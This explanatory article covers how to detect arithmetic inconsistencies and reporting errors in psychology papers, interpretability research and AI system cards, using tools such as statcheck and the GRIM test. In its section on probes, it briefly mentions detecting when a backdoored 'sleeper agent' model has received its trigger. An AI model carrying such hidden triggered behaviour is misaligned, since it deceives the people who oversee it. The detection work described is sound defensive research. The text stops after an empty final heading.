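# Detecting internal inconsistencies and reporting errors in interpretability papers and model cards

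## Reporting errors, and what interpretability papers and model cards report

Some mistakes in published research can be found by checking whether the reported numbers contradict each other. Suppose an AI developer writes that a language model refused 45 of 60 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80%. Since 45 out of 60 is 75%, at least one of these numbers is wrong, and a reader can tell without seeing any of the requests.

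An *internal inconsistency* is a set of two statements in one document that cannot both be true. The broader term *reporting error* covers any mismatch between what people did or found and what they wrote about it, whatever the cause. An inconsistency almost always points to a reporting error, but many reporting errors produce no inconsistency. For example, if a developer miscounted and printed "48 of 60, or 80%", the arithmetic would be correct but the claim would still be false.

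Contradictions need not involve percentages or statistics. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test set built from problems that peer reviewers raised, holds 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The most common were mismatches between a figure and the text, and contradictions inside a single figure. (Every paper in the set has at least one, so the collection gives no idea how common such errors are at the conference as a whole.)

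A check can show that reported numbers contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. In the refusal example, the developer may have meant 48 of 60, or the rate may be 75%. Four of the 60 transcripts may also have been unusable, in which case 45 of 56 does round to 80% and the sentence only fails to mention the missing four. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) give a statistical example in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, in which an author who types 1.203 instead of 12.03 creates a glaring mismatch with the probability printed beside it, even though the probability is correct. Resolving such a case requires the raw data.

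The cause of these errors is also uncertain. Often it will be a typing or copying slip, but in a survey that Nuijten and colleagues cite, about 20% of psychologists admitted to rounding a p-value down in their own favour. The evidence that errors are a warning sign of something worse is mixed. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar reported in 2011 that papers whose authors did not share their data had more errors. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* describes a later attempt that did not find the same link in data from another study. Arithmetic checks cannot establish the intent that fraud requires, and they will miss an invented dataset that was analysed correctly, because its numbers will agree.

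A failure to replicate doesn't imply a reporting error, because an accurately reported result can still be a fluke. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 published claims, of which 151 (55%) gave statistically significant results in the original direction. The other 123 claims may well come from papers without any reporting errors.

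An interpretation can also be wrong when the arithmetic is correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Recalculating the numbers in either paper would not have revealed this. Judging whether a claim goes beyond its evidence is also much less mechanical than checking arithmetic. For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models independently repeated ratings of how strong a causal claim interpretability papers were making. Their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

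### Three levels of checking

What a checker can establish depends on the material available. A checker with only the document can recompute percentages, add up table columns, and compare the abstract with the results and the figures with the text. This takes minutes or hours and requires no permission.

A checker who has *the document plus its artefacts* (the code, data, logs and model versions behind a result) can rerun the same analysis and see whether it produces the printed numbers. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves the word *reproducibility* for this kind of check.

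In a *new analysis*, the checker may keep the data and change the *specification* (the complete set of analysis choices, such as metric, threshold and method) to see whether the conclusion holds under other defensible choices (*robustness*). The checker may instead study the same question using independent data (*replicability*).

Nuijten's *The Four-Step Robustness Check* proposes four steps in order of increasing effort: check internal consistency, rerun the original analysis, try alternative analyses, and collect a new sample. There is little point in spending months replicating a result whose own table does not add up. Starting with internal consistency also matters because the data needed for later steps are often unavailable. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports on SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers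 examined papers from the social and behavioural sciences. They found data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they could test, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. The rate of precise reproduction was 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 11% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

A new analysis gave a different picture again. SCORE had at least five analysts rework each of 100 papers in their own way from the same data. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow band around the original result, though 74% supported the same conclusion. (The same announcement counts six accompanying preprints near the top and five further down, an internal inconsistency that anyone can spot and that changes nothing of substance.)

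SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility correlated only weakly, so correct arithmetic is weak evidence that a document would pass other kinds of checks. An arithmetic error is still an error, regardless of what a replication later finds.

### The statistics a checker needs

Many papers in psychology, and some in machine learning, report a significance test. The test summarizes a result as a *test statistic*, such as *t*, which measures the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data. The *degrees of freedom* reflect how much independent information went into the test, and usually grow with the sample. These two numbers determine the *p-value*, which is the probability of a test statistic at least this extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

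The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so when a paper reports all three, readers can recompute the p-value and compare it with the reported one. The program statcheck automates this check. Nuijten and colleagues ran it on psychology articles from 1985 to 2013 and found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the articles with tests the program could read.

Rounding complicates the comparison. Nuijten and colleagues give the example "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", where 28 is the degrees of freedom. A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but an author would print 2.0 for any value from 1.95 to 2.05. This range, the *rounding interval*, corresponds to p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because the lower end is below .05, the two statements can both be true, and a fair checker accepts them. If the author had printed 2.00, the interval would be 1.995–2.005,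 every corresponding p-value would be above .05, and the two statements would contradict each other. This would also be a *decision inconsistency* (called a gross inconsistency in early papers), which means that the recomputed p-value falls on the other side of the significance threshold from the printed one.

Percentages also have rounding intervals. A printed 80% can stand for any value from 79.5% to 80.5%, and with 60 requests, 48 is the only number of refusals that gives a percentage in that range. The GRIM test applies the same reasoning to averages.

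All of this depends on the *denominator*, the number of items, trials or runs used to compute a percentage or mean. Denominators are easy to get wrong. *PRISMM-Bench* reports that 29 papers, or 7.6%, had more than one inconsistency, but 29 of its 353 papers is 8.2%. Dividing 29 by its 384 inconsistencies gives 7.6%, so the reported percentage probably uses the wrong denominator.

Precision and recall measure how accurately a person or program checks papers for errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged errors that are real, and *recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags. If a set of papers contains 30 errors and a program raises 20 flags, 15 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. Low precision wastes authors' time and can embarrass people who did nothing wrong. If recall is low, the absence of flags is little evidence that a paper has no errors.

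### What an interpretability paper does and prints

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer into a score for every possible next word. Researchers try to work out what information the activations carry and which parts of the network do what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods.

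A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers report its accuracy and, ideally, its accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is the first accuracy minus the second, and a low value suggests that the probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A detector may only need the information to be present. Barez and colleagues cite simple probes that detected when a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, had received its trigger. The reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

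To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on it. In *activation patching*, they replace the activations of one component, often with those from a run on an altered input, and measure how the output changes. For example, a competent model should complete "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". If the difference is 3.0 in the normal run and 1.2 after the patch, the component's effect is 1.8. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change how components rank in apparent importance.

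A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. They test it by disabling the rest of the model, typically by feeding it activations from an altered input, and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. The result is the circuit's *faithfulness*. A widely used score has this form:

faithfulness = (circuit − altered input) ÷ (full model − altered input)

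With logit differences of 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the altered input and 2.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness score is (2.5 − 0.5) ÷ (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.80. Barez and colleagues point out that the score can exceed 1, fall below 0, or become enormous when the values for the full model and the altered input are close together. A checker would therefore be wrong to flag a faithfulness of 1.1 as impossible.

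Even a high score depends on assumptions that papers may not state. *Position* (2026), an audit of such assumptions, examines a well-known study by Wang and colleagues of how the language model GPT-2 Small handles sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Wang and colleagues did not state the assumption that their circuit includes every causal pathway involved, which leaves a gap in their argument even if all their numbers are right.

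Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to rewrite the activations as a few active *features* from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Papers report the size of the dictionary, usually a whole multiple of the length of the activation list, and the average number of features active at once. They may also report the share of *dead* features, which never or almost never activate. Barez and colleagues put this at up to 10–50% in poorly tuned autoencoders. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the rewritten activations replace the real ones. Readers can check some of these numbers against each other. For example, activations of length 2,000 and an eightfold expansion give a dictionary of 16,000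 features, so a paper that reports 12,000 alongside those figures is inconsistent.

### Model cards and system cards

A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019. Developers of the most capable models now usually publish a much longer *system card* instead. The two names overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic's changelog for its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records replacing "model card" with "system card" on one page. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes the more serious complaint that most system cards still focus on the model and leave out the system around it, such as access controls, logging and rate limits.

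*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that technical categories of information were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half of the cards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is typical of the long form. It reports tests that the company ran before release, including tests of the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research. Anthropic ran these under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. Companies use such results to decide on safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company concluded GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework, and strengthened its protections before release. An error in the numbers behind such a judgement may lead a company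 to choose the wrong safeguards.

An error in one model card can also affect later cards that rely on it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anyone checking the later judgement therefore has to check the earlier one too.

Checkers sometimes need to take care to establish what a number refers to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms with different safeguards, so a refusal rate measured on one form may not hold for the other. Cards can also change after publication, so a checker should note the version's date along with the number. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which of its alignment tests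 it had constructed after training, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

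## Recomputing p-values from the reported statistics

In 2011 Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker began recalculating the p-values in psychology papers by hand. Michèle Nuijten recalls in Retraction Watch's *Making error detection easier* (2015) that they did this partly because psychologists guard against their own expectations when collecting data but not when analysing it. Checking by hand is slow and error-prone, so Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote statcheck to automate it. Anyone can run it for free in R or on a website.

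### How statcheck works

Statcheck first converts an article to plain text. Web pages usually convert well, but PDFs are less reliable. Some publishers insert symbols such as "<" and "=" as images, which are lost in the conversion, and some symbols are converted to the wrong character. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the example of an equals sign turning into a 5.

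The program then searches the text for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, such as "*t*(37) = −4.93, *p* < .001". Here 37 is the degrees of freedom and −4.93 is the test statistic. Besides *t*, the program recognises *F* (which compares several averages at once), *r* (correlation), χ² (usually for counts) and *Z*. Later versions also recognise *Q*, which is common in meta-analyses, where the results of many studies are pooled.

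Statcheck recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. By default it assumes a two-tailed test, which counts extreme results in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only those in the direction the researchers predicted, so its p-value is half as large if the effect went that way.

Finally, statcheck compares the recomputed p-value with the printed one, allowing for rounding of the test statistic. It flags an inconsistency if no value in the rounding interval produces the printed p-value, and marks decision inconsistencies separately, using a threshold of .05 by default. It counts a printed "*p* = .000" as an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. It counts a printed "*p* = .05" as significant because Nuijten and colleagues found that authors had treated 94.3% of 236 such results as significant.

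Users can also switch on a search for one-tailed tests. If the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appear anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any result whose p-value would be consistent if the test were one-tailed. The rule is crude because the word may describe a different analysis.

A careful reader would question some results that statcheck passes. In the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, Nuijten gives the example of a "significant difference, *t*(99) = 1.95, *p* = .05". The recomputed value is .054, which rounds to .05, so statcheck does not flag the result even though the difference is not significant.

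### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = .04. The test statistic could have been rounded from any value between 1.945 and 1.955, which gives two-tailed p-values between .0606 and .0619. These all round to .06, so the reported p-value is wrong if the test was two-tailed and the other reported numbers are correct. The error is a decision inconsistency because the reported value is below the .05 threshold and the recomputed values are above it.

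The one-tailed p-value is half as large, between .0303 and .0309, and rounds to .03. A one-tailed test therefore does not explain the printed .04 either, and statcheck would flag the result even in an article that mentions one-tailed tests. (If the effect had gone against the prediction, the one-tailed p-value would be about .97.) The same test statistic with other printed p-values gives other verdicts:

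| Printed result | Recomputed p-value | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = .06 | .061 | Consistent |
| *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = .08 | .061 | Inconsistency, but not significant either way |
| *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = .04 | .061 | Decision inconsistency |
| *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = .03, in an article that mentions one-tailed tests | .031 (one-tailed) | Consistent, if the one-tailed search is on |

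Statcheck stops there, but a person can narrow down the cause a little. The degrees of freedom cannot be the only mistake, because as they increase, the two-tailed p-value for a *t* of 1.95 falls towards .051 and never gets as low as .04. A typo in the test statistic would explain the mismatch, since a *t* of 2.15 gives a p-value of .040, and the result would then be significant. But the p-value may equally be the wrong number, in which case the result is not significant.

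### How often published p-values are inconsistent

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight major psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. It extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one decision inconsistency.

The rates per p-value are much lower, at 9.7% for inconsistencies and 1.4% for decision inconsistencies. The share of articles with an error depends heavily on how many tests each one reports. If 5% of results were wrong at random, an article with 20 tests would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%), but on average only 9.0% of the p-values in its articles were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates of the eight journals. The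 share was high because its articles had more p-values, with a median of 19 against 11 overall.

In the five journals with data for the whole period, Nuijten and colleagues found that the share of inconsistent p-values mostly held steady or fell. They had expected that errors might be increasing, because other researchers had reported signs that questionable research practices were on the rise. Two of the five journals went from around 10–15 tests per article to about 30, so more of their articles had at least one inconsistency. The data end before journals began running statcheck during peer review. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) link that practice to a faster fall in errors.

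Decision inconsistencies were also more common among p-values that authors reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). At these rates, roughly 3,100 results across the journals were significant as printed but not when recomputed, and about 500 were the reverse. Those counts exaggerate the difference in error rates because authors reported nearly four times as many significant results as nonsignificant ones. The overall effect was small, with 76.6% of the printed p-values significant, compared with 74.4% of the recomputed ones.

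Deliberately rounding p-values down would produce this tilt, but Nuijten's *Using “statcheck” to Detect and Prevent Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies* describes two ways it could arise without dishonesty. Researchers may double-check disappointing results but not welcome ones. Or the errors may be random, and journals may prefer to publish the papers in which an error created a significant result. Some of the tilt could also come from statcheck itself. If an author runs a one-tailed test without using any of the words statcheck searches for to identify such tests, the reported p-value will be half the recomputed one, and some of those results will appear to have been wrongly reported as significant.

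The tilt is a reason for concern about the literature, but it cannot show that any particular author cheated. About six in seven inconsistencies do not change whether the result is significant, and an author gains little by reporting a p-value of .37 instead of .38. Nuijten suggests more ordinary causes, such as statistical software that puts the two degrees of freedom of an *F*-test in separate tables, or authors who report the sample size in place of the degrees of freedom.

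Earlier researchers had found similar rates without statcheck. In Nuijten and colleagues' comparison, Bakker and Wicherts found that 11.9% of p-values were inconsistent in 333 psychology articles, and Caperos and Pardo found 12.2% in Spanish psychology journals. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found 11.5% in 44 medical articles. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar found only 4.3%, but they looked only at results reported as significant and accepted "*p* = .000". In the three psychology studies, between 45% and 53% of articles had at least one inconsistency. In *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, Veldkamp and colleagues report a higher figure, 63% of 697 articles, but they used an early version of statcheck, so this is not an independent confirmation.

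Later studies applied statcheck to other fields. Colombo, Duev and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, found an inconsistency in 38.7% of 173 articles and a decision inconsistency in 6.4%. Of the individual p-values, 6.3% were inconsistent and 0.5% were decision inconsistencies. Colombo and colleagues left out one article in which all 15 tests were inconsistent, nine of them decision inconsistencies. Including it would have raised the rate of decision inconsistencies among p-values to 0.9%. The excluded article reported "χ²(120) = 9.8, *p* = .002", for which statcheck recomputes a p-value of 1. With one degree of freedom, a χ² of 9.8 gives .0017, which rounds to .002. The article probably gave its sample size where the degrees of freedom belong, and its conclusion may have been fine.

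Meta-analyses also contain reporting errors. Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, found at least one inconsistency in 39.1% of the 87 meta-analyses the program could read, and a decision inconsistency in 8%. Some of these meta-analyses came from the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports that 27 of the 150 results in that group (18%) were inconsistent, though only two of the 27 were decision inconsistencies.

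Cyber security is probably the field closest to machine learning. Groß (2020), in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, reports that 14% of 252 complete test results in papers published between 2006 and 2016 were wrong. That figure counts all 34 results that statcheck flagged, five of which Groß judged to be false alarms. Without those five, the rate is 11.5%, still close to the rates in psychology.

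### The dispute over accuracy

Schmidt raised the main objection to these figures in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), arguing that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. Running many tests increases the chance of a fluke, so researchers often correct for it. With three tests, they can divide the significance threshold by three or multiply each p-value by three. An author who multiplies the p-values turns .01 into .03 and prints it beside the original test statistic. Because the two no longer match, statcheck flags the result as an error even though the correction was legitimate.

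In their 2015 article, Nuijten and colleagues judged the problem negligible because only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the most common correction. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they acknowledged that corrections were more common than they had thought, but argued that the corrections did not explain the high error rates.

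*Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis (Pleunes, 2025), reports the counts behind that argument. Among articles selected by type of correction, 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12.2%) were associated with a correction. If the same share held for the whole psychology sample, excluding these inconsistencies would lower the rate of inconsistent p-values from 9.7% to about 8.5%. So Schmidt was right about the flaw, but it does not overturn the main finding. It matters more for a single paper. For the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which adjusts the degrees of freedom when researchers measure the same people repeatedly, a third of the inconsistencies were associated with the correction.

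(Corrections can also cause the opposite problem. As Böschen points out, statcheck will confirm a p-value as consistent when the author should have corrected it and did not.)

The 2017 study also measured statcheck's accuracy against 1,120 results already checked by hand. The program extracted 685 of them. Its reported accuracy on those was between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error. These figures are less impressive than they sound because only 34 of the 685 results were inconsistent by the ordinary definition, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate.

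Precision and recall are more informative. The counts below are the ones Pleunes reproduces, and the precision follows from them:

| Setting | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34 | 26 | 0 | 57% |
| One-tailed search on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 60% |
| Default, strict definition | 52 | 8 | 0 | 87% |
| One-tailed search on, strict definition | 47 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

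The ordinary and strict definitions classify only 18 results differently. Seven were printed as "*p* = .000". The other 11 used a correction similar to Greenhouse–Geisser but were printed with the uncorrected degrees of freedom. Whether these 18 are errors depends on the purpose of the check. The printed numbers are inconsistent, and an editor might reasonably ask for a fix, but the analysis behind them may have been sound. The lower figures for precision are therefore the better ones for estimating how often researchers get their statistics wrong.

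For decision inconsistencies, the default setting produced eight correct flags and six false alarms. Turning on the one-tailed search produced seven correct flags, no false alarms and one miss. These results are encouraging for the errors that matter most, but the counts are very small.

(One cell in the bottom row of this table was wrong in the original validity study. Pleunes recalculated the percentages, found that they did not fit the five false alarms printed there, and contacted the authors, who corrected the number to one.)

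Statcheck's recall depends on whether errors in results it did not extract count as misses. With the one-tailed search on, it caught 29 of the 34 errors among the results it extracted, a recall of 85%. In a later version of the critique, Schmidt added an estimate of the errors among the 435 results that statcheck had not extracted, which raised the number of misses from 5 to 27 and lowered the recall to 52%. Both calculations are correct. The 85% describes how well statcheck detects errors in the results it extracts, while the 52% describes how many of a paper's errors a user can expect it to catch.

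Groß, who did not develop statcheck, tested it on the security papers. Of its 34 flags, 29 were correct, a precision of 85%, and Groß found no missed errors among the 252 complete results. Three of the five false alarms came from corrections for multiple tests, and in the other two statcheck had misidentified the type of test. Security researchers mostly use simple tests and rarely correct their p-values, which probably reduced the number of false alarms. More of the flags would be false in a field where corrections are routine.

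### Results that statcheck cannot read

Statcheck's dependence on the APA format is a bigger limitation than its false alarms. The program misses a result if the author puts another number between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "*F*(2, 70) = 4.48, *MSE* = 6.61, *p* < .02". It also misses results with a semicolon instead of a comma, with square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or with two tests combined in one phrase. It misses most results in tables too, because tables tend to give the degrees of freedom once, in a caption or note.

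Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results, including 21 patterns that it failed to read. One of these contained a p-value of 3.45, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Böschen's complaint is essentially that statcheck silently skips the worst errors. Statcheck also misread many unfamiliar statistics as χ². Given "*R*2(12) = .3, *p* < .05", where *R*² measures how well a model fits the data, it computed a meaningless p-value and flagged a decision inconsistency. Made-up examples show which failures are possible but not how common they are in real papers, and Böschen is the author of a competing program. However, the validity study by statcheck's own developers also found that it missed many results, leaving 39% unread.

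Outside psychology, the program often finds few results it can check. It found usable results in only 87 of the 402 meta-analyses that Nuijten and Polanin collected, and Hartgerink found them in 30.4% of 167,318 articles from four publishers. In the security papers, 1,523 of 1,775 p-values (86%) lacked the numbers needed to check them. Groß compared these papers with the *Journal of Media Psychology*, which requires the APA format, and found that every article there with p-values had at least one that could be checked. Among the papers that could be checked, the error rates in the two fields were about the same. The reporting rule seems to have made errors easier to find but no less common.

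A report with no flags may therefore mean only that statcheck found nothing to check. The R version gives users a rough way to tell by reporting the APA factor, the share of detected p-values that belonged to a complete result in the right format. If it is 0.1, statcheck did not check nine in ten of the p-values it detected. The unchecked results are probably no more accurate than the checked ones, since Nuijten and colleagues saw no sign that error rates differ between results inside and outside the format.

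More flexible programs can recover many of the missing results. In *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* (2021), Böschen compared statcheck with get.stats, the competing program, which accepts many more ways of writing a result. It found more results than statcheck in every journal and file format tested. (The article also understates statcheck's reach. It gives the size of the psychology sample as 39,717 articles instead of 30,717, which lowers the share with readable results from 54% to 42%.)

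Pleunes extracted the numbers with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI language model, and did the recalculation with ordinary code. This method recovered 805 of 869 results (92.6%) from 40 of the articles in the validity study. The comparison with statcheck's 61.2% somewhat favors this method, because Pleunes excluded eight articles whose tables were missing from the web version.

Tables need a different approach. The program in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) extracts test results from tables and recomputes the p-values where it can. If a table omits the degrees of freedom, users can have the program treat *t* as *Z*, which assumes a large sample. For a *t* of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of .051 instead of the correct .061. This approximation will catch gross errors, but a checker should not use it to accuse anyone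 of misreporting a result close to the significance threshold.

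## Testing whether a reported mean or score is arithmetically possible

Statcheck needs a complete significance test, but many papers base their claims on averages. A checker can test some of these without a p-value. If every observation is a whole number, the total is also a whole number, and dividing it by the sample size can only give certain averages. Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this fact into a method in *The GRIM test*, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

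### Which averages are possible

Suppose 16 people each rate something from 1 to 10 in whole numbers. Their mean is a whole number divided by 16, so the possible means are 1/16, or 0.0625, apart. Starting at 7, the first four are 7, 7.0625, 7.125 and 7.1875, which normally round to 7.00, 7.06, 7.13 and 7.19 to two decimal places. A reported mean of 7.10 is therefore impossible. So is 7.12, if the authors rounded a final 5 up, as is usual.

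In general, a checker multiplies both ends of the printed mean's rounding interval by the sample size *N* and looks for a whole number between them. For a mean *M* printed to *D* decimal places, the condition is:

(*M* − 0.5 × 10^−*D*) × *N* ≤ total < (*M* + 0.5 × 10^−*D*) × *N*

A mean of 7.10 from 16 people requires a total between 113.52 and 113.68, and that range contains no whole number. For 7.13, the range is 114.00 to 114.16, so a total of 114 works. For 7.12, the range is 113.84 to 114.00, but the formula excludes the upper end, so 114 doesn't work.

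That last case is ambiguous because a total of 114 gives a mean of exactly 7.125, and some software rounds such ties to the nearest even digit, which gives 7.12. Brown and Heathers therefore accept ties rounded in either direction. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) counts such means as failures but labels them borderline.

The choice of rounding rule can determine whether a mean passes. The same commentary describes a trial with cancer patients that reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40. These would need totals of 227 and 231, which give 5.675 and 5.775 before rounding. A commenter on PubPeer, a site for discussing published papers, called the means impossible, and the journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. But both means pass under Brown and Heathers' rule, so they are weak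 evidence of an error by themselves.

Brown and Heathers illustrate the test with an invented experiment on whether a soft drink makes people believe that pigs can fly. The 28 people who had the drink report an average belief of 5.19 on a seven-point scale. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21. The mean of 3.87 for the 27 people in the control group is also impossible. In the story, someone has moved each mean by 0.40 to make the difference significant, and the true means were 4.79 and 4.27. (The "true" control mean fails the test as well. With 27 people, a total of 115 gives 4.26 and a total of 116 gives 4.30.)

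A failed test means that the mean, the sample size or the description of the scale is wrong. Recomputing the significance test can sometimes narrow down the cause. In another of Brown and Heathers' examples, two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the test statistic is *t* = 2.31. If the author types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the mean becomes impossible for 44 people. The printed means then give *t* = 3.36 instead of the printed 2.31, so a typo made after the test was run is a good explanation. If the recomputed *t* had matched the printed one, such a typo would be unlikely. The author might instead have misstated the sample size or the scale, or the means might have been wrong before anyone ran the test.

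### When the test loses power

A mean printed to two decimal places can end in 100 different ways, from .00 to .99. With *N* people, only about *N* of those endings are possible, so GRIM has roughly a (100 − *N*)% chance of detecting a randomly wrong mean, or 84% for 16 people and 25% for 75. With 100 or more people, every ending is possible, so the test cannot detect any errors.

The more errors an article contains, the more likely it is that at least one will fail the test. If an article with 75 people per group has six mistyped means, the chance that all six pass is about 18%.

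Extra decimal places make the test work on much larger samples. With three, it works for samples of up to about 1,000. The same limit applies to a percentage printed to one decimal place, since 29.1% is 0.291. Brown and Heathers leave readers the exercise of showing that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible. It is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. This form of the test is the relevant one for benchmark percentages in system cards.

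Psychologists often average several questions into one score, and the effective *N* is then the number of people times the number of questions. If 21 people each answer three questions with whole numbers, the effective *N* is 63. Brown and Heathers give the example of a mean of 3.77 for such a scale, which is impossible because a total of 237 gives 3.76 and 238 gives 3.78. With 25 people and five questions, the effective *N* is 125, and two decimals are not enough to reveal an impossible mean. But if the reported mean is the average of each person's five-answer total, each observation is a whole number and the effective *N* is 25.

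Averaging over repeated runs makes more scores possible. Suppose researchers test a model five times on the same 60 questions and report its average accuracy. The five runs give 300 answers in total, so an average of 80.3% is possible (241 of 300 correct). No single run could produce that score, because 48 correct answers out of 60 give 80.0% and 49 give 81.7%. A checker who overlooked the repeated runs would wrongly report an error. An average of 80.2% is impossible with one run or five.

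This calculation works only if every run has the same number of scored questions. If the researchers dropped a few unusable answers from some runs, the average of the five percentages may not be a multiple of 1/300.

### How often published means fail

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals that contained the word "Likert". A Likert scale is a common type of rating scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They excluded 189 articles, mostly because the articles had no suitable data or their samples were too large. Of the remaining 71 articles, 36 (50.7%) had at least one mean or percentage that appeared impossible.

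Brown and Heathers judged the problems minor in 15 of the 36 articles, with one or two likely typing errors that had little effect on the conclusions. Five had moderate problems. The other 16 had more inconsistencies, and in some of those, more than half of the testable numbers failed.

The 50.7% applies only to articles that the test could examine. Small studies may have more errors than large ones, perhaps because their teams have less help managing data, as Brown and Heathers suggest. But the test misses many wrong means even in small samples, so the true share among the 71 could be higher.

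To find out whether the flags were right, Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. They obtained data for eight and enough information to check the numbers for a ninth. Authors refused to share data for five articles, did not reply about two, and agreed to help with another four but did not send the data. For the remaining article, the lead author had left academia and a co-author did not know where the data were. Many of these authors had signed a commitment to share data for verification when they published.

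All nine articles had at least one confirmed reporting error. In their preprint, Brown and Heathers report that two needed extensive corrections, but in the abstract of the journal version, *The GRIM Test*, they report three.

Nine out of nine overstates the precision of the test, because only eight of the articles had errors of the kind that GRIM detects. In the ninth, Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question, and the means they had suspected were correct, although the article had other problems. They requested data only for the more serious cases, so the result is little evidence of how many of the 15 minor cases were real errors.

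The most common cause was a wrong denominator. Some authors excluded participants from the analysis but still counted them in the reported sample size. Others did not adjust the sample size for questions with missing answers. One article gave the wrong sample size in the first sentence of its methods section, written out as a word, so a typo is unlikely.

Other errors were more serious. In one case, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so it treated one group's mean and standard deviation as data from two more participants in the other group. In another, Brown and Heathers found so many errors in the analysis that they thought there was a strong case for retraction. An impossible mean is often harmless, but it can help locate more serious errors.

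### Wrong assumptions and false alarms

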